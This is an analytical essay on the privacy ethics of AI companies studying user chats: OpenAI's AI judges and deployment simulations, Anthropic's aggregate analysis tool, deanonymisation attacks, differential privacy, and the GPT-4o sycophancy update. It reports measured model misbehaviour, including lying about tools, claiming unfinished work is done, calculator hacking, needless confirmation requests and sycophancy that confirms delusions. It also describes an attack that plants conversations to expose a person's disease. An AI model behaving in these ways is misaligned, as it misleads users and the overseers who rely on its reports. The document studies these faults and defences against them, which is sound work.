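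People also had to read some of the chats the judges read. OpenAI tested the judges on examples from real traffic and from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, comparing their severity scores with labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. As judges improve, they should need less checking, but a company that stopped checking altogether couldn't tell when they were wrong.

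### Whether a machine's reading counts as reading

The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005, writing about government surveillance, that a machine can't invade anyone's privacy. He wrote that a computer is not a sentient being, and that by sifting messages it keeps people from reading most of them. The argument seems even easier to make for a chatbot, since the user has already shown the words to a machine. If ChatGPT may read about a user's divorce to answer a question, it is hard to see what further harm a second model does by reading about it to check the answer.

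Posner was thinking of software that searched for names and phone numbers, but an AI judge infers how a person feels and why, and writes this down with quotations. Before such models existed, a company that wanted to know which of its users were becoming distressed would have needed a huge staff to read their conversations. Whether or not the judge understands anything, its notes give the company new knowledge about a person that the company can act on.

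The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a better test, under which a use of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a scan with a colleague but not with the patient's employer. An AI judge that checks a reply for errors is fairly close to what a chatbot user might expect, since the purpose is to improve the answers. A judge that recorded users' moods to decide when to show them advertisements would violate the norms, even if no person saw the records.

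One of Sheahan's examples shows how easily the purpose of a search can shift. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message that begged someone for a gift card. The judge flagged the conversation because the user seemed distressed, then identified the message as a possible romance scam. Sheahan classes this as possible misuse by the user, which may lead to action against the account. Preventing fraud is a good reason to act, and OpenAI's policies allow it. But the search began as a check on the model, and someone who agreed to help improve ChatGPT might be surprised that they could lose their account because of it.

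Users are more exposed when a person reads a quotation. An employee who reads the man's line about his divorce can recognise him, remember it or repeat it. The employee also sees the quotation without the rest of the conversation, so a bitter remark about a former wife may look worse than it did in context. Because the judges look for worsening moods, the users whose words employees read are more likely than average to be distressed. For its published examples, OpenAI translated the text where needed, removed direct quotations and rephrased the judges' findings. This protects users' privacy from the public, but not from the staff who prepared the examples.

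### Deployment simulation, step by step

Williams and colleagues divide a deployment simulation into five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply, in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as they can manage.
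3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named before.
4. For every known kind, an AI judge with fixed instructions labels each new reply. The share of replies at fault becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same judges label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

They simulate only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, letting the exchange run on for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

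Of the study's 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had settings that allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, which for most means they had left a default on. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, chats by OpenAI's own staff, and traffic from the programming interface and the coding tool Codex. Software removed account identifiers and identifiable information from the remaining chats before the researchers used them, and the researchers published only totals and comparisons.

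The researchers also left out conversations with attached files, but for technical reasons. Conversations in which people upload a medical letter or a tenancy agreement are therefore excluded because of a software limitation. If OpenAI fixed that limitation without making a separate decision about privacy, they would no longer be excluded.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in forbidden content (92 per cent), compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16.

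Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5. According to OpenAI, the median error was also a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger than that.

The results for GPT-5.4 show what the method can do and how badly it can fail. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for the nine kinds of misalignment that Williams and colleagues tracked.

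| Misalignment | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Saying it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
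| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Stating facts it knows to be unfounded | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The invented search in the man's conversation is an example of lying about tools, which became about three times more common in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A company that trusted the forecast could have delayed the release, trained the model further or warned users. OpenAI says it has already used insights from the method in decisions about development and release.

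The simulation predicted that calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser for arithmetic, would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The method's main success involved the same fault. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1, where the fault first appeared, they found that their automated audit would have caught it before the public did. That is encouraging, but it is based on one fairly common fault, and they ran the audit after the fact.

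The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT. They had used a different system for generating replies, which they have since corrected. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5 if they had copied ChatGPT's conditions perfectly. An estimate for a habit that depends on the browser tool could easily be wrong when the replayed tool behaves differently.

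The simulation's average score was no better than if OpenAI had simply assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would remain as common in GPT-5.4 as it was in GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, including forbidden content, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning of large changes, which matter most for a release.

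The forecasts were also not all made in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised it on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, so the team couldn't have fitted the revision to them. They later corrected two mistakes in their comparisons, and both corrections made the method look worse.

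These results justify some use of people's conversations, though less than the headline figures suggest. Companies will probably also want more data in future. The researchers suspect that the most recent conversations give the best forecasts, which would mean collecting new ones constantly, and a more faithful replay would need more of the original context. To replay a conversation about a deposit, a company might need the search results that ChatGPT saw, and to replay an AI agent's work in someone's files, it would need those files.

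### Employees' work as test material

OpenAI tried this more demanding kind of replay with data from its own staff. The researchers took about 120,000 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages and actions, from employees who used GPT-5.4 for coding. They used these records to forecast how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because an agent takes actions. If an unreleased model could reach live systems during a test, it might leak information or damage something. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses from other conversations, and read-only access to network services. A further model then compared pairs of real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one.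 Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The employees had less formal protection than ChatGPT's users. The paper's statement about permission settings and de-identification explicitly excludes this experiment, and the researchers describe no separate choice for staff. The simplest justification is that the work belongs to the company, since employees wrote company code with a company tool. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in knowing whether its next agent will sabotage or mishandle its systems, and its staff are far more likely than most users to understand what a replay is.

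The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees' consent a problematic basis for using their data, because few people can say no to an employer without worrying about the consequences. American law gives employers more freedom to monitor work accounts, although some states, such as New York, require written notice. A form asking every OpenAI engineer to agree would look like better consent than a default setting in ChatGPT, but the engineers' agreement might be less voluntary.

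Limits on use would protect employees better than a signed consent form. For example, an engineer might break something and ask the agent to help her repair it before her manager notices. A researcher studying the agent doesn't need to know who she is, but her manager could use the record to judge her work. Removing names and banning the use of these records to assess staff would remove most of that risk. The ban would not hinder the research, because it studies the agent rather than the employees.

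### Whether people can be wronged by something they never notice

The main defence of reading and replaying conversations is that neither changes anything for the user. Someone who gets a worse answer in an experiment has grounds to complain, because the company changed what they received. The man with the deposit got the same answer he would have got anyway and lost no time or money, and his conversation helped to catch a fault that misleads other people. On this view, asking for his consent would not protect him from any harm.

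The argument has some force. Hospitals review old patient records to find out where treatment went wrong, often without asking each patient, and most people would want them to. But the argument assumes that people can be wronged only through what they experience, and few people believe this about their own lives. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. Something bad has happened to him even though he never finds out. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary also wrongs the friend, even if the friend never finds out.

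Writing about privacy in 1971, Stanley Benn argued that secretly watching people is wrong because they choose what to do in the false belief that they are alone. This applies to chatbots even though nobody alters the user's answer, because users decide what to type according to who they think will read it.

A woman might tell a chatbot something she has told nobody else, that her husband is not the father of her child, and ask it to keep the secret. Such requests are common, according to Tech Times UK. If the assistant promises, software could later remove the names from the conversation, an unreleased model could write a new reply, and an AI judge could find no fault with it, leaving no trace except that a total goes up by one. Alternatively, a contractor could read the whole conversation, along with a summary of her earlier chats that mentions her town and her job.

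The user notices nothing whether a stranger reads her conversation or the company replays it without anyone reading it. Reading it is plainly less acceptable, so acceptability depends on more than what she notices. A stranger who reads it learns something she had decided nobody should know, and might be able to work out who she is. Her objection to the replay is much weaker, because no person learns anything about her and the replay might help to stop the next model from giving someone in her position bad advice. She might still have preferred that the company leave the conversation alone, and a company that lets users refuse gives some weight to that preference.

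A company can't fully answer her by pointing to the warning on its help page, because she asked the assistant directly and it told her something different. The warning is still sensible, and it means that OpenAI did not hide the practice. The argument that the practice doesn't change users' experience also holds only while users don't know about it. Once it is public, some users will write more guardedly and get less useful help.

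The promise of secrecy is the kind of fault reviewers look for, because the assistant couldn't keep it. OpenAI might be able to find it only by having someone read the conversation, which would break the promise. The company could avoid the problem by training its models to answer such requests truthfully, saying that they can't guarantee secrecy, that people at the company or its contractors may read the chat, and that a temporary chat would keep it out of model improvement. She would then learn about human review before she told the secret, or at least before she told all of it.

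## Analysis in which no person reads the conversations

Companies can also study conversations in aggregate, where models process the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. Someone who told a chatbot a secret would then not have to worry about a stranger reading it. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic first used to learn what people do with Claude and later to study how Claude affects them.

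### How Anthropic Insights works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's stages. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses these to group the conversations into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still seems to reveal something private.

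Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. To test the tool's accuracy, they had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. The tool assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct topic out of 20. In a similar test with harmful topics, it assigned 84 per cent correctly.

People also had to read some real chats at the start, although the tool was designed to avoid this. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with the model's summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Safety software had flagged half of these conversations as potentially harmful, but the other half were a random sample, so reviewers read about 100 ordinary chats.

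The version Anthropic uses for safety work leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, because its purpose is to find accounts that break the rules. It exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked suspicious. It also showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with job applications or Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

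The research version is poor at finding rare faults because it hides clusters below a minimum size to protect users. Suppose the minimum were 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, a fault that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 conversations would appear seven or eight times, too few to be reported. Calculator hacking, at the rate OpenAI measured in GPT-5.4, would appear about 88 times and could be reported if the software put most of the cases in the same cluster.

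### What Anthropic learned about Claude's influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use this tool on Claude's own conduct. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looks for ones that could disempower users. The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Claude could disempower the man with the deposit in all three ways. It might assure him that his landlord is part of a conspiracy, call his former wife a narcissist before he has made up his own mind, or write her a cruel message that he sends and regrets.

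A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Potential distortion of reality is mild if the AI leaves a small factual error uncorrected, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. Opus also rated conditions that might make users easier to influence, including vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.

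Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential for distorting values and for distorting actions was rarer, but each type appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

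The cluster descriptions show that Claude mostly distorted reality by agreeing too readily, and only rarely by inventing facts. When users who believed they were under surveillance described everyday coincidences, Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In other clusters, it labelled users' partners toxic or abusive, or wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them. Not all of this is misalignment, because someone who asks for help with an awkward message and sends it unchanged may have got what they wanted.

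Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

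Users often liked such answers, so OpenAI's search for worsening moods would miss many of them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only where people had acted against their own values or judgement, and often regretted it. A company that trained its models on thumbs-up ratings alone could make this fault worse.

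Such conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the kind of people who rate conversations may also have changed.

The rates are approximate, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. On a set of conversations that people had also labelled, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a generous standard for a four-level scale, since a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more when a fault is rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, two-thirds of the reported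 rate for reality distortion.

Privacy rules also limited the researchers to single conversations. They could see a man become convinced of a plot against him but not whether he dropped the idea a week later. To find out, Anthropic would have had to follow individual users over time, which the tool is meant to prevent.

### Whether anyone can find a person in the results

Aggregates protect people's identities better than transcripts with the names removed. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI that its Interviewer tool had conducted, with some details redacted. Northeastern University reports that its professor Tianshi Li identified some of the participants with an off-the-shelf language model. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) explains that the method matched scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers.

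A person's writing style can identify them. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Claude recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from short pieces she had never published, including a student progress report. Most people would be harder to recognise because they have published less than Piper, but filtering out names and addresses would not have protected her. A description such as "disputes with landlords" leaves out both a user's style and the details of their story.

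This protection fails if the descriptions quote users. In *CanaryBench* (2026), Deep Mehta planted traceable details, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations and had software describe each group with examples from it. Planted details appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. When Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier, no planted details appeared, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The test favoured the filter, which searched for the same patterns that Mehta had planted.

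Mehta didn't test Anthropic Insights, which instructs its models to describe conversations without private details. Mehta's test is still relevant to it because the published descriptions in the disempowerment study include short phrases in users' voices. Sharma and colleagues call these illustrative and say they do not quote users at length.

A deliberate attack is harder to stop than an accidental quotation. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who wants to know which disease a particular person has discussed with Claude. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and can read the published cluster descriptions. They plant conversations to land in the same cluster as the target's and make its description reveal the disease. The researchers tested this on their own copy of the system, with 100 invented medical conversations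 as targets and 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as background.

Without the descriptions, an attacker could guess the disease correctly for 22 per cent of targets. With them, the best version of the attack was right for 39 per cent when Claude models ran the system. The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from a copy of the system that ran on Qwen, a different family of models. A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when a description clearly matched the target and named a disease. With Claude, it gave an answer for just 17 per cent of targets, but it was right every time, and the attacker could tell that the descriptions had revealed those people's diseases.

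The attack succeeds less often in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Anthropic's real studies use larger samples than these, so the risk to any one person is probably lower.

The result for the final privacy check is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on scale. Across the four families of models they tested, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions from which their attack had extracted a disease. The AI checker flagged none of them, and more than half received its top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that the symptoms were common. Although each detail was common, the combination pointed to one person.

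Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It draws conversations at random and reveals the dates they came from only after a study, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A rough calculation supports this view. If users had 100 million conversations in the period and a study drew 250,000, the target's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample.

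Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now know a study's design in advance, so one of them, or an acquaintance, could plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic analyses planted conversations and dishonest researchers separately, but not a researcher who plants conversations. Inside knowledge would make the attack easier to design, but it would not put the target's conversations in the sample. An attacker willing to target anyone might do better, but nobody has tested this.

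Anthropic also paid for an outside test of the data from its 2026 pilot. In the pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied conversations through the tool. For the test, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the descriptions it planned to publish, $1,000 of credit for using Claude, and two weeks to try to identify someone. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive features of the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

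The audit is good evidence that an outsider can't easily identify users from that set of descriptions. Anthropic staff had already read every description and had altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study. Imperial's team attacked the reviewed descriptions, so their result is weak evidence of how well the automatic stages work alone. They also did not plant any conversations or examine the company's internal use of the tool. The data will stay public while models get better at combining clues, so two weeks of failed attempts in 2026 don't guarantee that users will be hard to identify later.

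### Differential privacy

Anthropic's safeguards depend on models following instructions and on attackers finding the work too hard. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Computer scientists state it by comparing two sets of records, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

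Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so the published result is almost equally likely with or without the extra record. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many conversations in its sample were about deposits. The true count is 100 with the man's conversation and 99 without it. The company adds random noise, a whole number k that it draws with probability

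((1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε)) · e^−ε|k|.

With ε = 1, the company adds no noise 46 per cent of the time, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 97 per cent of the time. Suppose it publishes 103. If the man's conversation is in the sample, the true count is 100 and the noise must be 3, which has a probability of 2.30 per cent. If it is not, the true count is 99 and the noise must be 4, which has a probability of 0.85 per cent. The first probability is e, or about 2.7, times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. An observer who began with even odds that the man's conversation was in the sample could therefore become at most 73 per cent sure, whatever number the company published and whatever else the observer knew.

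Noise of this size hardly affects a count of 5,000 but could make a count of 5 useless. Text is harder to protect than numbers because there is no simple way to add a little noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using differential privacy.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Google that avoids this problem by never showing conversations to the model that writes the descriptions. The system groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise, then adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small groups. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts in each group, and a second model writes a description using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Further processing of a differentially private result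 can't weaken its privacy guarantee, so the second model can't reveal more about a conversation than the keywords do, even if it ignores its instructions.

Every step that draws on the conversations uses part of a privacy budget, and the values of ε add up. The table lists the total for each setting, including the part used to build the keyword list. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Anthropic's tool also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

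| Privacy setting | Total ε | Most that an observer's odds could multiply | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | About 24 million times | 72% |
| Low | 14 | About 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | About 3,000 times | 27% |
| High | 5 | About 150 times | 8% |

These results are discouraging. Even the strictest setting could multiply an observer's odds by about 150 in the worst case, although a result would usually reveal far less. At that setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and more than nine-tenths of the topics disappeared. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in most comparisons, but someone looking for misalignment most needs the unusual topics that the noise removes. A list of 200 common keywords may also have no word for a fault that nobody has seen before.

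Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. If the man had ten conversations about his deposit, their combined limit would be ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Urania resisted the CLIOPATRA attack better than Anthropic's design did, even with far more permissive settings than those in the table. Against a copy of Anthropic's tool, every disease that the attacker confidently named was correct. Against Urania, 15 to 51 per cent were correct with ε = 25, depending on the model, and 58 to 100 per cent with ε = 50, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack and would naturally favour formal guarantees, but the comparison supports that preference.

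Another Google system addresses a risk that Urania leaves open, that the company itself might look at the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Google already uses in its products. A person's device encrypts the data before sending it, and only approved programs in sealed sections of a server's hardware can obtain the key. A model there summarises each upload, and the system releases only differentially private totals. Outsiders can inspect the code and verify that the server can run nothing else on the data, so they don't have to rely on a promise not to look. The design depends on the hardware's maker being honest, and it does not yet stop leaks through indirect signs such as how long a program runs.

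### Whether anonymity can take the place of consent

One argument is that a company should not need a user's permission if nobody can learn anything about that user from the results.

1. Consent protects people from harm by exposure.
2. Aggregates expose no one.
3. So analysis that produces only aggregates needs no consent.

As far as anyone has shown, the claim that aggregates expose no one is nearly true of the published data. Imperial's team identified nobody, and CLIOPATRA would be very hard to carry out against a chosen person in a real study. The remaining risk is small compared with the risk of letting a contractor read the conversation. But a small risk to each person can still matter when a company analyses millions of conversations about illness, debt and divorce, and the people at risk don't know it.

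Aggregate results can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly, a harmless finding. If they had found that speakers of some minority language often asked how to evade immigration rules, officials might have treated all its speakers with suspicion, including those who had never used Claude. Anthropic protects small, identifiable groups, such as a single congregation, but accepts conclusions about large ones because they are the point of the research. It relies on the people who design and approve each study to handle the risk to large groups.

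Individual consent would do little to solve this problem. A speaker of that language could refuse to take part and still be harmed by the finding. Before the study, someone, preferably a person who knows the group, has to ask whether the results could be used against it.

Consent protects people from exposure, but it also lets them decide what they contribute to. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with high rates of diabetes. Members believed they were helping to study the disease. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the samples. The tribe objected largely to what the researchers had used its blood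 to study, so removing every name from the data would not have resolved its complaint.

A Claude user could object in the same way. Someone might gladly help Anthropic catch false claims about web searches but not want to help it build a more popular product, and Tamkin and colleagues say the tool can serve both purposes. Mehta recommends that companies let people opt out of analytics, an option Anthropic does not currently offer.

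The objection is weaker here than in the Havasupai case. A summary of a chat about a deposit has none of the meaning that blood and ancestry had for the tribe, and people accept that shops count customers and cities count cars. The objection is weakest when the company is checking its own product for faults that hurt users, and it becomes stronger as the purpose moves further from the service, for example to research on society in general.

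Anthropic has already shown that it can take users' choices into account. For METR's study of its coding tool in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic used only conversations from consumers who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. This still left about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic describes no such restriction for the conversations that Stanford and Oxford studied, and does not explain the difference.

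Finally, the argument covers only the tool's output, although a model has to read all of the input. As with OpenAI's judges, much depends on what the company could do with the notes. In the disempowerment study, Claude rated 31,222 conversations as coming from people who were moderately or severely vulnerable, some of them suicidal or living with violence. Staff did not see which users these were. The notes from the first stage may also contain more than Anthropic intends. When Annamalai and colleagues asked a Claude model to leave private details out of its summaries of their invented patients' conversations, about half of the summaries still named the disease.

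Anthropic's own policy is the main thing separating these notes from a list of vulnerable people, since the safety version of the tool can already link results to accounts. Users have to trust the company to keep the two uses separate, even if it is sold or a government demands the data. Google's sealed hardware would reduce the need for that trust, but it would not satisfy someone who never wanted a machine to assess their state of mind.

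### Errors that nobody can check

Stronger privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and totals. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and Anthropic found such errors "hard to catch" because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

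Questions about misbehaviour are especially likely to produce exaggerated findings. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The tool's instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so it can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The accuracy figures from 2024 don't resolve this concern, because Tamkin and colleagues measured how well the tool identified topics, not how well it judged Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

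In the Oxford group's early results, Claude's warmth tended to go together with positive feelings in users, and its refusals with users pushing back. Both patterns are plausible, but Claude judged its own warmth and the users' feelings from the same text, so part of the link between them could come from a habit of describing pleasant conversations as warm on both sides. METR could check Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take against known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. There is no such record of how users felt or whether Claude flattered them.

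When OpenAI's judges reported that ChatGPT had denied an earthquake, someone could read the conversation to check the report. Anthropic's staff can't check a cluster about sycophancy this way without breaking the promise that makes the tool acceptable, but they could ask some users for permission. Reading a random 300 of the conversations the tool rated as severe would let Anthropic estimate the share of false alarms to within about six percentage points. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused, but even an imperfect sample would show whether "uncritical sycophancy" usually meant that Claude had encouraged a delusion or agreed with someone who was right.

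## Giving some users a different version of the model

Companies also study their models by changing the answers that users receive, and then any fault in the new version falls on those users.

AI companies give some users a different version of the model in several ways. In an A/B test, the company assigns users to versions at random, so any difference between the groups comes from the version or from chance. In a staged release, it gives a new version to a small share of users and then to more, intending everyone to have it unless something goes wrong. In a silent switch, it replaces the model a user has chosen, sometimes for a single message, with no notice on the screen. In continuous training, it trains the model on users' reactions and gives the updated model to users, whose reactions shape the next update.

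Users can rarely tell an A/B test from a staged release, because in both cases the product behaves differently from the day before. But an A/B test has a comparison group, so it can reveal a small change for the worse if someone measures the right thing, while a staged release mostly reveals faults bad enough to notice without a comparison.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an A/B test on a chatbot is OpenAI's. In spring 2025, its engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI picked the handful of candidates with the best intelligence and safety scores and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH stood out because users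 preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI went ahead despite the doubts of these few specialists because the results were good on nearly everything it had measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this decision "the wrong call".

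The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

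The accounts differ on how much staff knew beforehand. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI launched a version that its own specialists suspected of sycophancy, which its published rules already discouraged, and that would be worse than overruling a vague dislike.

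OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It is much harder to say how much lasting harm HH caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but these cases cover a longer period than the roughly four days when HH was the general default. The late March version that was then restored was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the time.

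GPT-4o itself lasted much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire it on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them protested because they found its successor cold.

### Why ratings and return visits missed the flattery

OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. These measure whether people liked an answer and came back. The man with the deposit could like a flattering answer and come back long before his landlord's reply showed him whether it had helped.

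Experiments with volunteers have since measured this effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or questioned it. People who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across this and two related experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings and return visits would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends. The experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

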